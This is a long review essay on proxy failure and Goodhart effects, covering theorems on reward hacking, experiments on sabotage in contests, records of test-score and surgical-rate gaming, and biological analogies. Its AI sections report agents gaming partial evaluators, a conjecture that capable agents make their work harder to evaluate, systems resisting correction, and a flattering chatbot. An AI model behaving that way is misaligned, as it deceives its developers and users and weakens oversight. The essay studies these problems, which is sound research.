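Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot cares only about its score. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, analyse an AI agent that also gives some weight to the goal, as Braganza's agents do. The agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several dimensions of quality, such as accuracy and clarity, and an evaluator measures only some of them. If a dimension has a true value of *w* and the evaluator rewards it at a rate of *r*, the agent behaves as if the dimension were worth

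λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluator measures it, and

(1 − λ)w if the evaluator does not.

The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the evaluation, rather than the goal, drives the agent's behaviour. Effort on each dimension brings diminishing returns. Wang and Huang prove that the agent puts less effort into the unmeasured dimensions than its designer would want. They present this as an application of Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory of workers with several tasks.

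The proof covers any training method that leaves λ above zero, but it does not show that the loss is large. Suppose there are two equally valuable dimensions, the evaluator rewards one at its true value and ignores the other, and quality in each is the square root of the effort spent on it. Ideally, the agent would divide its effort equally. At λ = 0.5 it puts 80% of its effort into the rewarded dimension, and total quality is only 5% below the ideal. At λ = 0.9 it puts in 99% and the loss is 23%, so most of the harm comes from agents that give the goal very little weight.

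Wang and Huang hope to predict such distortions before a system goes into use. Their distortion index divides the agent's effective weight on a dimension by the dimension's true value. Developers can often calculate *r* directly from the reward model, the program that scores answers during training, and can estimate *w* by asking users or experts. They claim that an index above 1 on a measured dimension means that the agent will put too much effort into it. This does not follow when effort is limited, because whether a dimension gets too much effort then depends on how its index compares with the others. Suppose three equally valuable dimensions have indices of 5.5, 1.5 and 0.5. With the same square-root rule, the second gets only 7% of the effort instead of a third, because the first takes nearly all of it.

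Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows as AI agents gain more tools. Every pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking, so 10 tools may create 55 dimensions of quality and 100 tools 5,050. If developers can check five dimensions per tool, coverage falls from 91% to 10%. However, the theorem about effort does not show that losses rise in proportion to the share of unchecked dimensions, and those dimensions may matter little. Developers can also test whether the whole task succeeded, which may catch a bad interaction that nobody listed. Wang and Huang reply that a single overall score can steer an agent in only one direction. This is true, but Baker's cosine rule shows that one direction is enough if it is the right one. Developers would need a score that gives every important feature its proper weight, and counting dimensions does not show how close they can come.

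Wang and Huang also conjecture that sufficiently capable agents will start to put effort into making their work harder to evaluate, but they state that they have not proved this.

### How much a designer would have to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider an agent that fully understands its environment and can find the best plan for any objective. They ask how much information about people's true preferences its objective must contain to be safe.

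Marklund and colleagues use an agent that acts at random as their benchmark. A robot that moves at random falls over and achieves nothing, good or bad. A highly capable robot with an arbitrary objective might rearrange the world to suit that objective, which would be far worse. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between these two levels, so catastrophe in their model results from the agent's competence.

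They prove that the information required is at least roughly the amount needed to pick out one safe outcome, multiplied by 1/p, where *p* is the chance that the agent can bring about a given outcome. The factor 1/p arises because the designer does not know which outcomes will be possible. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being achievable, the designer has to identify about a million safe outcomes before the agent can expect to achieve one.

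How demanding this bound is depends on how rare safe outcomes are. In the simplest version of the model, suppose that 1% of outcomes are safe, that *p* is one in a million, and that the agent must reach a safe outcome at least half the time. The bound is then about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which is tiny compared with the data used to train an AI model. Marklund and colleagues, however, suggest that describing one outcome of a coding agent's work, with all its prompts, data and logs, might take terabytes, and that a designer might need millions or billions of such descriptions. But picking out a *safe* outcome requires that much information only if almost none of the possible outcomes are safe.

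The bound also assumes that learning about one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this by sorting outcomes into groups of similar ones, but the agent still learns nothing about one group from another. People's preferences are more regular than that. Someone who does not want a blackout in one city is unlikely to want one in another. The theorem therefore identifies conditions under which a fixed objective is dangerous, but does not show that real training meets them.

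The same paper proves a more encouraging result, called Goldilocks' Law. The agent starts from the best behaviour available without any information and is penalised for departing from it. Some proxy and some level of optimisation pressure will then produce a better result than the starting behaviour, however little information the designer can provide. The main condition is that the starting options sometimes differ in value. A crude hint can then steer the agent towards the better ones, while the penalty keeps it away from the extreme plans that exploit the proxy's flaws. The proof does not show how to find a suitable proxy or level of pressure, and the improvement may be very small.

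### Changing the proxy

All of the results that show harm assume a fixed proxy, so one remedy is to revise the proxy as conditions change. At the point (4, 2) in Neth's example, the resources needed for one more unit of happiness could instead produce about four units of beauty at the current rate of exchange. A designer who knew this would switch the proxy to beauty.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeated revisions of this kind can lead to the best possible state. At each stage, the proxy must include the feature where resources add the most value and the one where they add the least, while the robot leaves all the others unchanged. Neth points out that the designer must be able to measure every feature, since any of them may need to enter the proxy at some stage, and must know how much each contributes to the true value. A designer who could do this would hardly need a proxy. The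 proof also relies on Compactness.

Designers can instead learn about preferences as they go. Marklund and colleagues suggest that people could comment on what an agent does, and that the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of. Their theorem on catastrophe does not apply to such an agent, because it covers only objectives fixed in advance. They do not settle when continual revision would be enough. Such revision requires people to see bad outcomes, and recognise them as bad, before the damage is done.

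A third option is to combine several proxies, which works well against random error. If the committee in the first example averaged four independent scores for each of its 1,000 candidates, the winner's merit would rise from 2.3 to 2.9. Averaging does not help with a feature that all four scores leave out.

### Stopping early

A designer who cannot improve the proxy can stop optimising it before it does harm. Neth calls one version of this "chill optimization", which means pursuing the best available proxy, stopping when things start to get worse, and looking for a better one. In his example, an optimiser that started at (3, 3) and stopped when the goal's value first began to fall would reach a value of about 6.58, compared with the best possible 6.64.

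Stopping the optimisation when the true value starts to fall requires far less knowledge than revising the proxy at every stage, because the designer has to know only whether that value is rising or falling. Even this is difficult to know if the features the proxy omits are invisible or the harm appears years later. The value may also fall for unrelated reasons, such as a natural disaster, and stopping would then abandon a useful policy. With an AI system, the designer must also be able to switch it off.

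Maier and colleagues want developers to stop well before any decline, or to limit the size of their models, because they believe a capable system might resist correction once things had gone wrong. Developers would then not have to observe the turning point. But nobody can tell how large a safety margin is sufficient without some idea of where the turning point lies, and an unnecessarily large margin gives up value. From a start at (2, 2), for example, stopping at a score of 3 gives a value of 5, while continuing to a score of 4 would have given 6.

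Developers can also penalise a system for departing from behaviour they already trust, as in Goldilocks' Law. They then need to measure how far the system departs from that behaviour, instead of measuring the goal. But Majka and El-Mhamdi cite a proof that, with the usual measure of distance and heavy-tailed scores, some policies can earn an arbitrarily high proxy score with only a small penalty while doing badly on the goal.

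Competition makes every form of stopping harder. A single planner who notices that optimising the proxy has begun to harm the goal can stop, but a laboratory that stops alone will lose out to its rivals. Stopping early then requires an agreement or an authority that can bind all the competitors.

### How soon the harm arrives

The theorems about omitted features describe where an unlimited search ends, but not how long it takes, whether value falls steadily or suddenly, or whether a real optimiser would ever get that far. Neth notes that any conclusion about speed requires further assumptions about the path. In his example, an optimiser that ran out of time at a score of 4 would have done no net harm, but with different costs, value could fall from the first step.

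The results on random error are more informative because they relate harm to how selective the optimiser is, but the selectivity at which harm begins varies enormously. In the cases El-Mhamdi and Hoang compare, merit is the goal and the error's standard deviation is only 1/256 of merit's. When merit is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, harm can begin at around the top 1% of candidates. When merit also follows a power law, but with a thinner tail than the error, harm begins only at about one candidate in four million. A hiring committee could easily be selective enough to reach the first level but never the second, while a computer that generates and scores millions of candidates could reach both.

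## Evidence from people: experiments and institutional records

The theorems and simulations show how a proxy could drift from its goal, but not how far real competitors let it drift. Experiments can measure this, because the researcher sets the rules and can observe the goal separately from the score. However, most experiments last an hour or two, long enough for people to respond to a reward but too short for practices to spread by copying. The records of schools, hospitals and scientific fields cover many years, but other things changed over the same period.

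### Contests in which rivals judge one another

Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007), in *Tournaments and Office Politics*, paid 160 students to spend half an hour preparing letters for the post. For each letter, they filled in a form letter, printed it, addressed an envelope by hand and put the letter inside. A US Postal Service letter carrier then counted the envelopes and rated how deliverable they were on a scale from 0 to 1. Multiplying the count by the rating gives the quality-adjusted output, which represents the goal.

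Some students earned $1 for each quality-adjusted envelope. Others worked in groups of eight in which the most productive student also won $25. In one version of the contest, a supervisor's assessment decided the winner. In the other, the winner was decided by the average of the assessments by the supervisor and the seven rivals, so students could improve their chances by undercounting rivals' envelopes or marking down their handwriting.

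| Pay scheme | Envelopes | Quality-adjusted output (letter carrier) | Quality-adjusted output (rivals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 per envelope | 13.7 | 11.1 | 11.7 |
| Contest judged by the supervisor | 14.8 | 12.3 | 11.3 |
| Contest judged partly by rivals | 12.3 | 9.6 | 7.6 |

The bonus raised output when the supervisor was the judge, but when rivals helped judge, output fell below the level students reached with no contest. Students mainly undercounted the output of people who had outproduced them, and in nine cases they reported that a rival had produced nothing. This fits the theory that saboteurs target the most able contestants. But students also marked their rivals down slightly in the supervised contest, where their ratings didn't affect anyone's pay, so strategy cannot explain all of this behavior.

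The letter carrier's count was lower because the students did less work, not because dishonest ratings destroyed any envelopes. Carpenter and colleagues think the students held back because they expected rivals to misreport their output. Only 60% of students in that contest expected an accurate report, and the fall in output disappears once the analysis takes this expectation into account. However, the students reported their expectations at the end of the session, after they had rated one another, so some may have reconstructed those expectations instead of recalling them.

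Dugar and Kamei (2025), in *Pay Inequity and Peer Dynamics*, ran a similar contest with 630 experienced vegetable packers in West Bengal, India. The packers worked in groups of three and had three minutes to fill a basket with tomatoes. A worker's score was the number of tomatoes multiplied by a quality rating between 0 and 1. In the main versions, every group shared 1,400 rupees, divided in ways that ranged from 600 for the winner and 400 for each of the others to 1,000 and 200. A day's wage in the area was 400 to 600 rupees. An expert judged some of the workers, while others were judged by their two rivals and, secretly, by the expert as well.

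The table compares the flattest contest with the steepest. All figures except those in the last column come from the expert.

| Judge | Tomatoes packed | Quality | Score | Quality according to rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 89 → 103 | 82% → 85% | 73 → 87 | – |
| Rivals | 87 → 103 | 83% → 72% | 72 → 74 | 77% → 51% |

Workers packed more tomatoes for the larger prize, whoever judged them. But when their rivals were the judges, workers also packed more carelessly, which cancelled almost the whole gain. Rivals gave poor ratings to good and bad baskets alike when the prize was large. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory of workers with several tasks suggests that workers then favoured quantity because careful packing no longer raised their ratings, while rivals could not as easily deny the number of tomatoes.

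The pattern was less regular in the other comparisons. Between the flattest contest and one of medium steepness, quality fell by five percentage points when the expert judged and by one point when rivals judged. The two kinds of judging took place months apart and with workers from different villages, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. The evidence for the effect of steeper prizes is stronger, because each worker packed under two prize schemes and Dugar and Kamei varied the order.

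The packers then chose which of their two schemes to work under. All of them preferred the steepest contest to the flattest when the expert judged, but 91% preferred the flattest when rivals judged. Most still avoided the steep contest when it offered a group 1,750 rupees instead of 1,050. People therefore leave a damaging competition if they can do so easily, but a young scientist has no such choice if every university hires by the same measure.

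Laboratory experiments on prize gaps are consistent with these results. In Harbring and Irlenbusch's *Sabotage in Tournaments*, both effort and sabotage increased with the gap between the prizes. Participants sabotaged each other less when the instructions used the word "sabotage". The wording didn't affect payoffs, so some of the restraint must have come from what participants thought of the act, which is roughly the role Braganza gives intrinsic motivation.

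In 1995 Spain's professional football league began to award three points for a win instead of two. Garicano and Palacios-Huerta, in a paper also called *Sabotage in Tournaments*, found that teams then attacked more but also obstructed their opponents more, and teams in the lead defended more heavily. The total number of goals did not change, and attendance suffered.

### Competition and moral behaviour

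Single experiments on whether competition makes people less moral had produced conflicting results. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, therefore invited independent research teams to design their own tests. They drew 50 of the 95 designs at random, and 45 of the teams delivered a working experiment. The organisers randomly assigned 18,123 online participants to these experiments, about 400 to each, and published every result. This prevented researchers from hiding failed experiments, which they often do when they publish one study at a time.

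On average, competition lowered moral behaviour by 0.086 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.144). Social scientists usually regard 0.2 as a small effect. A randomly chosen competitor would behave worse than a randomly chosen non-competitor about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if competition had no effect. The average was 0.066 without four designs in which unequal numbers of participants dropped out of the two conditions.

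The effect also depended heavily on the design. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effects had a standard deviation of about 0.17 across designs, twice the size of the average effect. If the true effects are normally distributed, competition would improve behaviour in about 30% of designs like these. Two researchers who each ran only one, different experiment from the set could easily have reached opposite conclusions.

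The experiments tested different parts of the theory. In one, participants solved puzzles and reported their own results, and those who reported more than a rival received an extra 70 pence. Lying helped them win, so this was a small-scale case of proxy-based competition. In another, participants competed for £10 by positioning sliders on a screen, then decided how much of a separate 50 pence to give to charity, which could not affect their rank. This experiment tested whether competing makes people more selfish afterwards. Such an effect would matter for Braganza's model because he assumes that competition leaves concern for the goal unchanged.

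In 26 of the 45 designs, the moral choice affected the chance of winning. Huber and colleagues found no clear difference between these designs and the rest, although with so few designs they could have missed a moderate one. Whether the competition offered money also made no clear difference.

The small average is a poor estimate of the harm that competition does in a profession, because participants competed once, online, against strangers and usually for small sums, whereas a scientist may compete for a career. Small effects could also accumulate if successful people passed on their habits, as they do in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, but the 45 experiments did not test whether habits are passed on.

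### Speed and accuracy in research

Tiokhin and Derex (2019), in *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*, used a task closer to the situation of scientists. Participants collected data before guessing a hidden fact, and more data made a correct guess more likely but took time to collect. Some participants earned a reward for every correct guess, while others could lose the reward to a competitor who guessed first. Competition led people to guess with less data, so they were wrong more often. In another version, participants had to solve arithmetic problems to obtain the data, and competition did not clearly make them work harder, as measured by how fast they solved the problems.

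Structural biologists face the same choice in their real work. They determine the shapes of proteins and other large molecules and deposit them in a public database, the Protein Data Bank, with objective measures of quality. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used these records to study more than 1,600 races between teams from 1999 to 2017. Kellogg Insight (2025) reports that the team that came second was only 2.6% less likely to publish, but it was almost 20% less likely to publish in a top-ten journal, and its paper received 21% fewer citations over five years.

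In a related study, *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein found that the most promising structures attracted the most competition, and that scientists finished them faster and to a lower standard. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first, which suggests that competition was at least part of the cause, though promising structures might also be harder to determine.

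These results support the theory's claim that people trade quality for rank, but they do not show that hasty methods spread from one generation of researchers to the next. *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science*, a paper by Tiokhin and other colleagues, examines that step only in a simulation. When the simulated scientists earned more for being first, the population evolved towards smaller samples. Giving more credit to the runner-up reduced the effect, and several journals have adopted reforms of this kind. Large rewards for negative results made samples smaller still.

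Dugar and Kamei's study of packers is also a limited test of a different selection process, in which people prone to sabotage gather in the most competitive jobs. Workers who had marked down their rivals the most were no more likely than others to choose the steeper contest. However, the packers chose only once, and none of them trained a successor.

### Sixty years of small samples

Smaldino and McElreath examined statistical power, the chance that a study detects a real effect, across several generations of researchers. They combined 44 reviews of published research in the social and behavioural sciences, covering papers from 1960 to 2011. The average power to detect a small effect, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups, was only 24%. A study needs about 80 people in each group to reach that power, and almost 400 to reach the 80% that textbooks recommend. Power showed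 no trend over the period, although the psychologist Jacob Cohen had drawn attention to low power in a widely cited 1962 paper.

The survey is good evidence that advice alone did not change what researchers did, but weaker evidence for natural selection. In the simulation, laboratories begin with good methods that get worse, whereas statistical power in the behavioural sciences was already low when the record began. Meanwhile, the pressure to stand out appears to have grown. Biologists newly hired by the CNRS had much longer publication lists in 2013 than in 2005, and between 1974 and 2014 the words "innovative", "groundbreaking" and "novel" became at least 25 times as common in the abstracts of biomedical papers. If stronger competition favours smaller samples, power should have fallen. Minimum standards at journals may have prevented this, but the survey did not measure them.

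### Psychology after the replication crisis

Around 2012, psychologists began to report that other researchers could not reproduce many well-known findings. Many journals and researchers then called for larger samples and stricter methods. Bogdan (2025), in *One Decade Into the Replication Crisis, How Have Psychological Results Changed?*, examined 240,355 psychology papers published between 2004 and 2024 to see whether these calls had an effect.

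Bogdan used *p*-values, which give the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect. Psychologists conventionally call a result significant if this probability is below 0.05. He calls significant results with a *p*-value of 0.01 or more "fragile", because results that barely pass the threshold fail more often when someone repeats the study. If every study had 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, about 26% of significant results would be fragile. The actual share was 32% before the replication crisis and had fallen to just over 26% by 2024, with improvement in every branch of psychology.

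Larger samples are a likely reason. The Association for Psychological Science's *How Psychological Study Results Have Changed Since the Replication Crisis Began* reports that the median sample in social psychology grew from 80 to 100 people in 2004–2014 to about 250. Mark Rubin, a psychologist not involved in the research, told Science in *‘A Big Win’* that the finding fits other recent signs of improvement.

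The new figures look much better than Smaldino and McElreath's, partly because the measure is different. Smaldino and McElreath calculated the power to detect a small effect of fixed size, while *p*-values reflect the effects that psychologists actually study, many of which are larger. For a study that compares two equal groups, increasing the sample from 90 people to 250 raises the power to detect a small effect from about 16% to 35%, but the larger study would still miss most small effects.

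Bogdan's results refute the idea that competition inevitably keeps methods poor, but not Smaldino and McElreath's own claim that methods deteriorate as long as institutions reward careless work. Some of the rewards seem to have changed. Leading journals used to publish slightly weaker results than other journals, and now publish stronger ones. Papers with few fragile results receive 22% more citations than papers in which most results are fragile. But universities may not have changed what they reward. Papers from the highest-ranked university have about 3.5 percentage points more fragile results than papers from the university ranked 1,000th, and this gap has hardly changed. About two-thirds of it arises because leading universities favour expensive topics, such as clinical and biological research, where large samples are hard to obtain.

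The reasoning becomes circular if poor methods count as proof of bad incentives and better methods as proof that the incentives have improved, because no record could then contradict the theory. A fair test needs a separate measure of the incentives, taken before the methods change. Journal placement and citations are useful measures, but they changed over the same years as the methods, so their changes may be a result of the reform as much as its cause. The most relevant measure would be whom departments hire, and the ranking of an author's university is a poor substitute.

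Samples began to grow rapidly around 2015, only a few years after the crisis began. Replacing a generation of researchers takes much longer, so established psychologists must have changed their own methods. This rapid change resembles the runs in which Braganza let agents choose their practices and the population settled almost at once.

Better incentives may explain why researchers chose larger samples, but so may online recruitment platforms, which had made participants much cheaper and quicker to find. This made careful work easier, so even a researcher who cared only about the number of papers might use larger samples.

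Strong *p*-values are also a proxy. Questionnaire studies tend to produce them more easily than memory experiments, which need many trials and sometimes several sessions. If journals rewarded strong *p*-values for their own sake, researchers could stop studying difficult questions. The literature would then look more reliable but become less useful.

Repeating the studies is a more direct test. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), a large team tried to replicate findings from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. About 49% of the papers replicated, and the median effect (measured as a correlation) was 0.10, compared with 0.25 in the original studies. Replication rates did not differ significantly by year of publication. But the team tested only about 16 papers per year, and the period ends soon after psychologists began to use larger samples,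 so these results cannot show whether the reforms worked.

### Test scores in Chicago

Education researchers can sometimes compare two tests of the same pupils, only one of which has consequences. In 1996 Chicago began putting schools on probation if too few pupils did well on a standardised test, and making low-scoring pupils in some grades repeat the year. Brian Jacob found in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (2005) that reading and mathematics scores rose sharply compared with earlier trends and with other large Midwestern cities.

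The pupils also took a state examination that mattered much less to them and their schools, and the policy did not raise younger pupils' scores on it. Jacob examined individual questions and concluded that the gains on the main test came from skills specific to that test and from pupils trying harder. Schools also placed more children in special education and gave less attention to science and social studies. Outright cheating was less common. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Steven Levitt estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4–5% of Chicago's elementary classrooms each year.

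The state examination is also an imperfect measure of learning. It covered somewhat different material, and children may not do their best on a test with few consequences. Jacob's negative finding also concerns only the younger pupils, so some of the older pupils' progress may have been genuine. Still, if the higher scores had reflected a broad improvement in reading and mathematics, the younger pupils should have done at least somewhat better on both tests.

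### Heart surgery in New York

In the early 1990s, New York State began publishing the death rates of heart bypass patients, first by hospital and then by surgeon, and Pennsylvania soon did the same. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons can see signs of risk that such adjustments miss. They can therefore improve their published rates by declining to operate on the patients most likely to die.

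The policy looked successful by the published measure. Peterson and colleagues (1998) found that deaths within 30 days of a bypass fell by 33% among New York's elderly patients between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19% nationally. They saw no sign that surgeons were refusing elderly patients.

A death rate among people who had surgery leaves out anyone a surgeon turned away. In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), David Dranove, Daniel Kessler and colleagues therefore followed elderly patients admitted with a heart attack, whether or not they later had surgery. They compared New York and Pennsylvania, which published surgeons' death rates, with the rest of the country. Surgeons in the two states had shifted towards healthier patients. Publication had some benefits, since very ill patients became more likely to go to the hospitals best equipped to treat them. On balance, though, treatment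 cost more and sicker patients had worse outcomes.

Dranove and colleagues limit this conclusion to the short run, because their data end only a few years after publication began. Surgeons and hospitals with poor results might later have improved or stopped operating. The researchers also assume that, without publication, heart patients in the two states would have fared like those elsewhere. Surgeons could not improve the study's result by choosing different patients, which is an advantage over the earlier research.

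### Selection or deliberate gaming?

Teachers in Chicago and surgeons in New York changed their behaviour within a few years of the new rules. That is too fast for them to have been replaced by the students of their most successful colleagues, so most of the change must have come from people adjusting their own work. We can't learn much about selection from either case, though it could have added to the effect later.

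Slower changes are harder to explain because most records contain only an average for each year. Suppose half the laboratories in a field test 40 people per study and the other half test 160, so the average is 100. If each small-sample laboratory trains three future laboratory heads, each large-sample laboratory trains one, and all of them keep their supervisor's methods, the next generation's average will fall to 70 entirely through selection. The average will also fall to 70 without any selection if every laboratory trains two future heads who deliberately use samples 30% smaller than their supervisor's.

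An equation that George Price published in 1970 separates the two. If *z* is a laboratory's sample size, *w* is the number of successors it trains, and Δz is the average difference between the successors' samples and its own, then

change in average z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄,

where Cov is the covariance, E is the average over laboratories and w̄ is the average number of successors. The first term measures selection, and is negative if laboratories with small samples train more successors. The second measures how far successors depart from their supervisors' methods. In the example, the first term is −30 and the second is zero if only selection is at work, and the reverse if the successors cut their samples.

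To apply the equation, researchers would have to link scientists to their supervisors and students, and record the sample sizes of their studies and which students went on to run laboratories. They would also have to compare scientists who work on similar topics, since a neuroscientist may use small samples and train many students for unrelated reasons.

Even then, the second term would mix deliberate gaming with honest imitation. A scientist might depart from her supervisor's methods to publish faster, or to copy a famous laboratory whose methods she thinks are sound, and both would count towards the term. Timing could help to tell them apart. Someone gaming a measure should respond soon after the rules change and ease off once the measure stops mattering, for example after getting a permanent post. Someone who believes the methods are sound has no reason to do either.

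An experiment could separate selective copying from deliberate gaming more clearly. Participants would play a research game like Tiokhin and Derex's in successive generations. Each newcomer would learn a method from one of the previous generation's highest scorers without being told how the scoring worked. In a control group, newcomers would learn from players chosen at random. If methods became more careless only when newcomers learned from high scorers, selective copying would be the cause, because none of the newcomers would know enough to game the score.

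## Arguments by analogy: from organisms and institutions to AI systems

Experiments and records about people bear on AI only if the same process can operate in systems without careers, salaries or consciences. In a 2024 paper, John and colleagues argue that it already operates in brains, companies and animal populations. Braganza wrote the paper with a neuroscientist, an economist and an ecologist, and the four met almost weekly for over three years to make sure they were talking about the same thing. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published it with 20 commentaries and a reply.

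### One mechanism in brains, companies and animals

John and colleagues describe every case in terms of a goal, a proxy, a regulator and agents. The regulator is the part of a system that gives feedback based on the proxy, and the agents are whatever receives that feedback. Neither has to be conscious, so in nature the goal is a state that the regulator acts as if it were trying to bring about.

| Case | Regulator | Agents | Proxy | Goal | What goes wrong |
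|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addiction | Brain circuits that prioritise behaviour | Neural representations of possible actions | Dopamine signals | The person's well-being | Drugs raise the signal directly |
| Office work | Managers | Typists | Keystrokes | Profit | Typists paid per keystroke reportedly tapped one key through lunch |
| Mate choice | Female birds | Male birds | Red plumage | A healthy mate | Some males have feathers that look redder without extra pigment |

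Addiction is the example least like ordinary cheating, because the neural connections involved cannot plan to game anything. A brain must divide limited time and energy among possible actions. Bursts of dopamine follow unexpected rewards and strengthen the connections that represent whatever the person was doing, which usually favours useful actions. A drug that directly triggers the dopamine signal strengthens the connections for taking the drug at the expense of other activities, regardless of the effect on the person's health.

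According to John and colleagues, pressure towards proxy failure arises under two conditions. Feedback based on the proxy must have consequences for the agents, and there must be ways to raise the proxy that do less for the goal. They expect complex systems to offer more such shortcuts, though they say nobody has rigorously tested this.

Competitive pressure does not always cause a proxy to displace the goal. Some signals are hard to fake because the quality they indicate produces them. In other cases all the agents raise their scores together, so the required score rises but the ranking stays informative. A regulator may also tolerate some error because a better measure would require too many resources. If regulators are themselves under selection, those with very misleading proxies may disappear.

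These exceptions make the theory more realistic but harder to refute, since its defenders can credit some constraint whenever a proxy stays accurate. A fair test would require naming the constraint in advance and predicting what happens when it weakens. In *Teleonomy, legibility, and diversity*, their reply to the commentaries, Braganza, John and colleagues (2024) recall worrying that a theory of everything might explain nothing. The original paper also acknowledges that the mathematical models used in different fields do not obviously fit together. The structure these cases share is a good reason to look for the same problem in AI systems, but it doesn't show how severe the problem will be there.

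The reply also separates two problems that several commentators had treated as one. In open proxy failure, the proxy was poor from the start. A reading test is a poor measure of a child's writing even if no teacher prepares pupils for it. In closed proxy failure, optimisation makes the proxy worse, as when teachers begin to drill pupils for the test. The two problems can call for opposite remedies. Relying more heavily on a proxy may still bring people closer to the goal if the proxy is merely incomplete, but will tend to make things worse if people are already gaming it.

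### Embryos and the proxy treadmill

A regulator can respond when its proxy fails, and the agents can then respond to the change. John and colleagues call the resulting arms race the proxy treadmill, a term from a 2020 paper that Dakota McCoy, one of the four, wrote with David Haig. Their main example is the hormones of early pregnancy in primates and horses.

Offspring are costly, so a mother may leave more descendants if her body ends a pregnancy early when the embryo is unlikely to thrive. An embryo benefits from surviving in any case. McCoy and Haig reconstruct what followed:

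1. Mothers' bodies used the level of luteinising hormone as a sign that an embryo was viable.
2. Embryos evolved a hormone of their own, chorionic gonadotropin, which mimics it.
3. As embryos produced more of the hormone, a given level became less informative, and mothers came to require more.
4. Embryos produced still more, and mutations changed the hormone's structure so that it stayed in the blood for longer.

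Embryos now make very large amounts of the hormone, and mothers require that much. Biologists infer these steps from the genes and hormones of living species, so the case is less direct evidence than an experiment would be.

John and colleagues expect three signs of a treadmill: instability, escalation (more of the same proxy) and elaboration (new or more complicated proxies). They see the same signs in universities, where publication counts rise and administrators keep adding new metrics. Braganza's simulation contains escalation (a rising survival threshold) but no elaboration, because its proxy is fixed.

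A regulator that tries to get off the treadmill by itself can suffer for it. Princeton University tried to stop grade inflation, but no other university followed. Students began to rank Princeton lower, and it eventually abandoned the policy. But a treadmill can also lead to improvement. For more than a century, drug companies have evaded rules and government regulators have rewritten them, and medicines are now far safer than when pharmacists sold arsenic as a universal cure.

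### Whose goal counts

The ecologist Peter Nonacs objected that two of the paper's biological examples are not failures. In one, John and colleagues had suggested that a peacock's tail may stop indicating health and spread only because peahens prefer it. Nonacs replied that a peahen's evolutionary goal is to have as many grandchildren as possible. If other peahens like large tails, a son with a large tail will have more offspring, so the tail is an accurate guide.

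Nonacs's other example was the race among newborn marsupials. In one observation, 18 newborn opossums competed for 13 teats. John and colleagues argued that the race favours newborns that put too much of their growth into strong forelimbs. Nonacs pointed out that the winners must also survive to become mothers, so evolution should favour the best balance between strong forelimbs and later health.

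Pernu (2024) generalized the objection in *Proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control systems*, arguing that whether a proxy fails depends on which system an observer has in mind. Addiction is a failure for a person with long-term plans, but the dopamine system is working as it should. Pernu suggested that one has to look at the larger system containing both to see which is in control.

Braganza and colleagues accept much of this. They hold that no goal is the correct one, and that proxy failure always depends on what one treats as the regulator, the agents and the goal. A mate's large tail can benefit an individual peahen while making the population worse off. If predators on an island caught every male with an above-average tail, the birds would waste less energy on display and might be fitter on average. Similarly, if all newborn marsupials had forelimbs half the size, the same ones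 would still win the race.

They disagree with Pernu that we should always look to the larger system. A company that sells an addictive product may do well in the market by exploiting its customers' dopamine systems, but the customers' goals arguably matter more than the market's. The reverse can also happen. Artificial sweeteners trigger taste receptors that evolved to detect sugar, so sweetness no longer indicates calories. This defeats the receptors' original function, but many people choose sweeteners for that reason.

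The reply is convincing but incomplete. Choosing a goal involves a judgement, but whether a proxy still tracks the chosen goal is a factual question. Someone must choose the goal before that question can be answered, and claims about AI systems often omit this step. A chatbot that flatters its users may raise its developer's revenue and please the users for the moment while giving them bad advice. Whether it is a success depends on whether the goal was revenue, momentary satisfaction or good advice.

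### The Hanoi bounty reconsidered

The most direct challenge to the paper's opening example came from a social psychologist, who thought the French authorities' goal was at fault. On the usual reading, they chose a bad measure of dead rats, and residents exploited it. The commentator pointed out that the French had built European sewers in a tropical city, where rats thrived, and then sent local people into the filth to catch them. The commentator thought that no way of counting rats could have saved the wider project of recreating France in Vietnam, and that the residents' behavior was better explained by a colonial government's impossible demands than by greed.

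As evidence, the commentator cited an experiment in which participants could earn money by misreporting a coin toss. They misreported it when the instructions seemed arbitrary, but not when the instructions were clear and the procedure was fair.

Braganza and colleagues agree that some goals, including this one, should be abandoned, but they don't think goals are generally the problem, because a worthwhile goal such as justice or safety can still benefit from an imperfect proxy. They also take the experiment as support for one of their own remedies, finding goals that regulators and agents share.

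In the two readings of Hanoi, the sewers explain why the city had so many rats, and the bounty explains why people bred more of them. The commentary also points to a problem that a better measure would not have fixed. In the terms of Braganza's model, residents had little intrinsic incentive to serve a goal that a foreign government had imposed on them, so only the difficulty of cheating deterred them from it.

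### Selection among whole systems

A misleading internal proxy can ruin a company. Suppose managers want profit and judge the sales department by its revenue, while the department judges its staff by the number of telephone calls they make. Staff may then cut calls short to make more, even if longer calls would sell more. Revenue falls, so the department's manager has a reason to change the measure. If nobody changes it, the company may go bankrupt. John and colleagues call this a proxy cascade, in which a test at the top limits how far the proxies at every lower level can drift. Natural selection sets a similar limit in animals, because a peacock whose tail is too heavy will not survive.

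The reply defends calling this a hard constraint, but a system can still be far from reaching a hard constraint. Suppose that every year 5% of companies with sound internal measures and 10% of companies with misleading ones close, and that copies of surviving companies replace them. Suppose also that employees learn to game the measures at some of the sound companies, and nobody fixes those measures.

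| Sound companies whose measures become misleading each year | Share of all companies with misleading measures in the long run |
|---|---|
| 1% | 19% |
| 3% | 57% |
| 6% | 100% |

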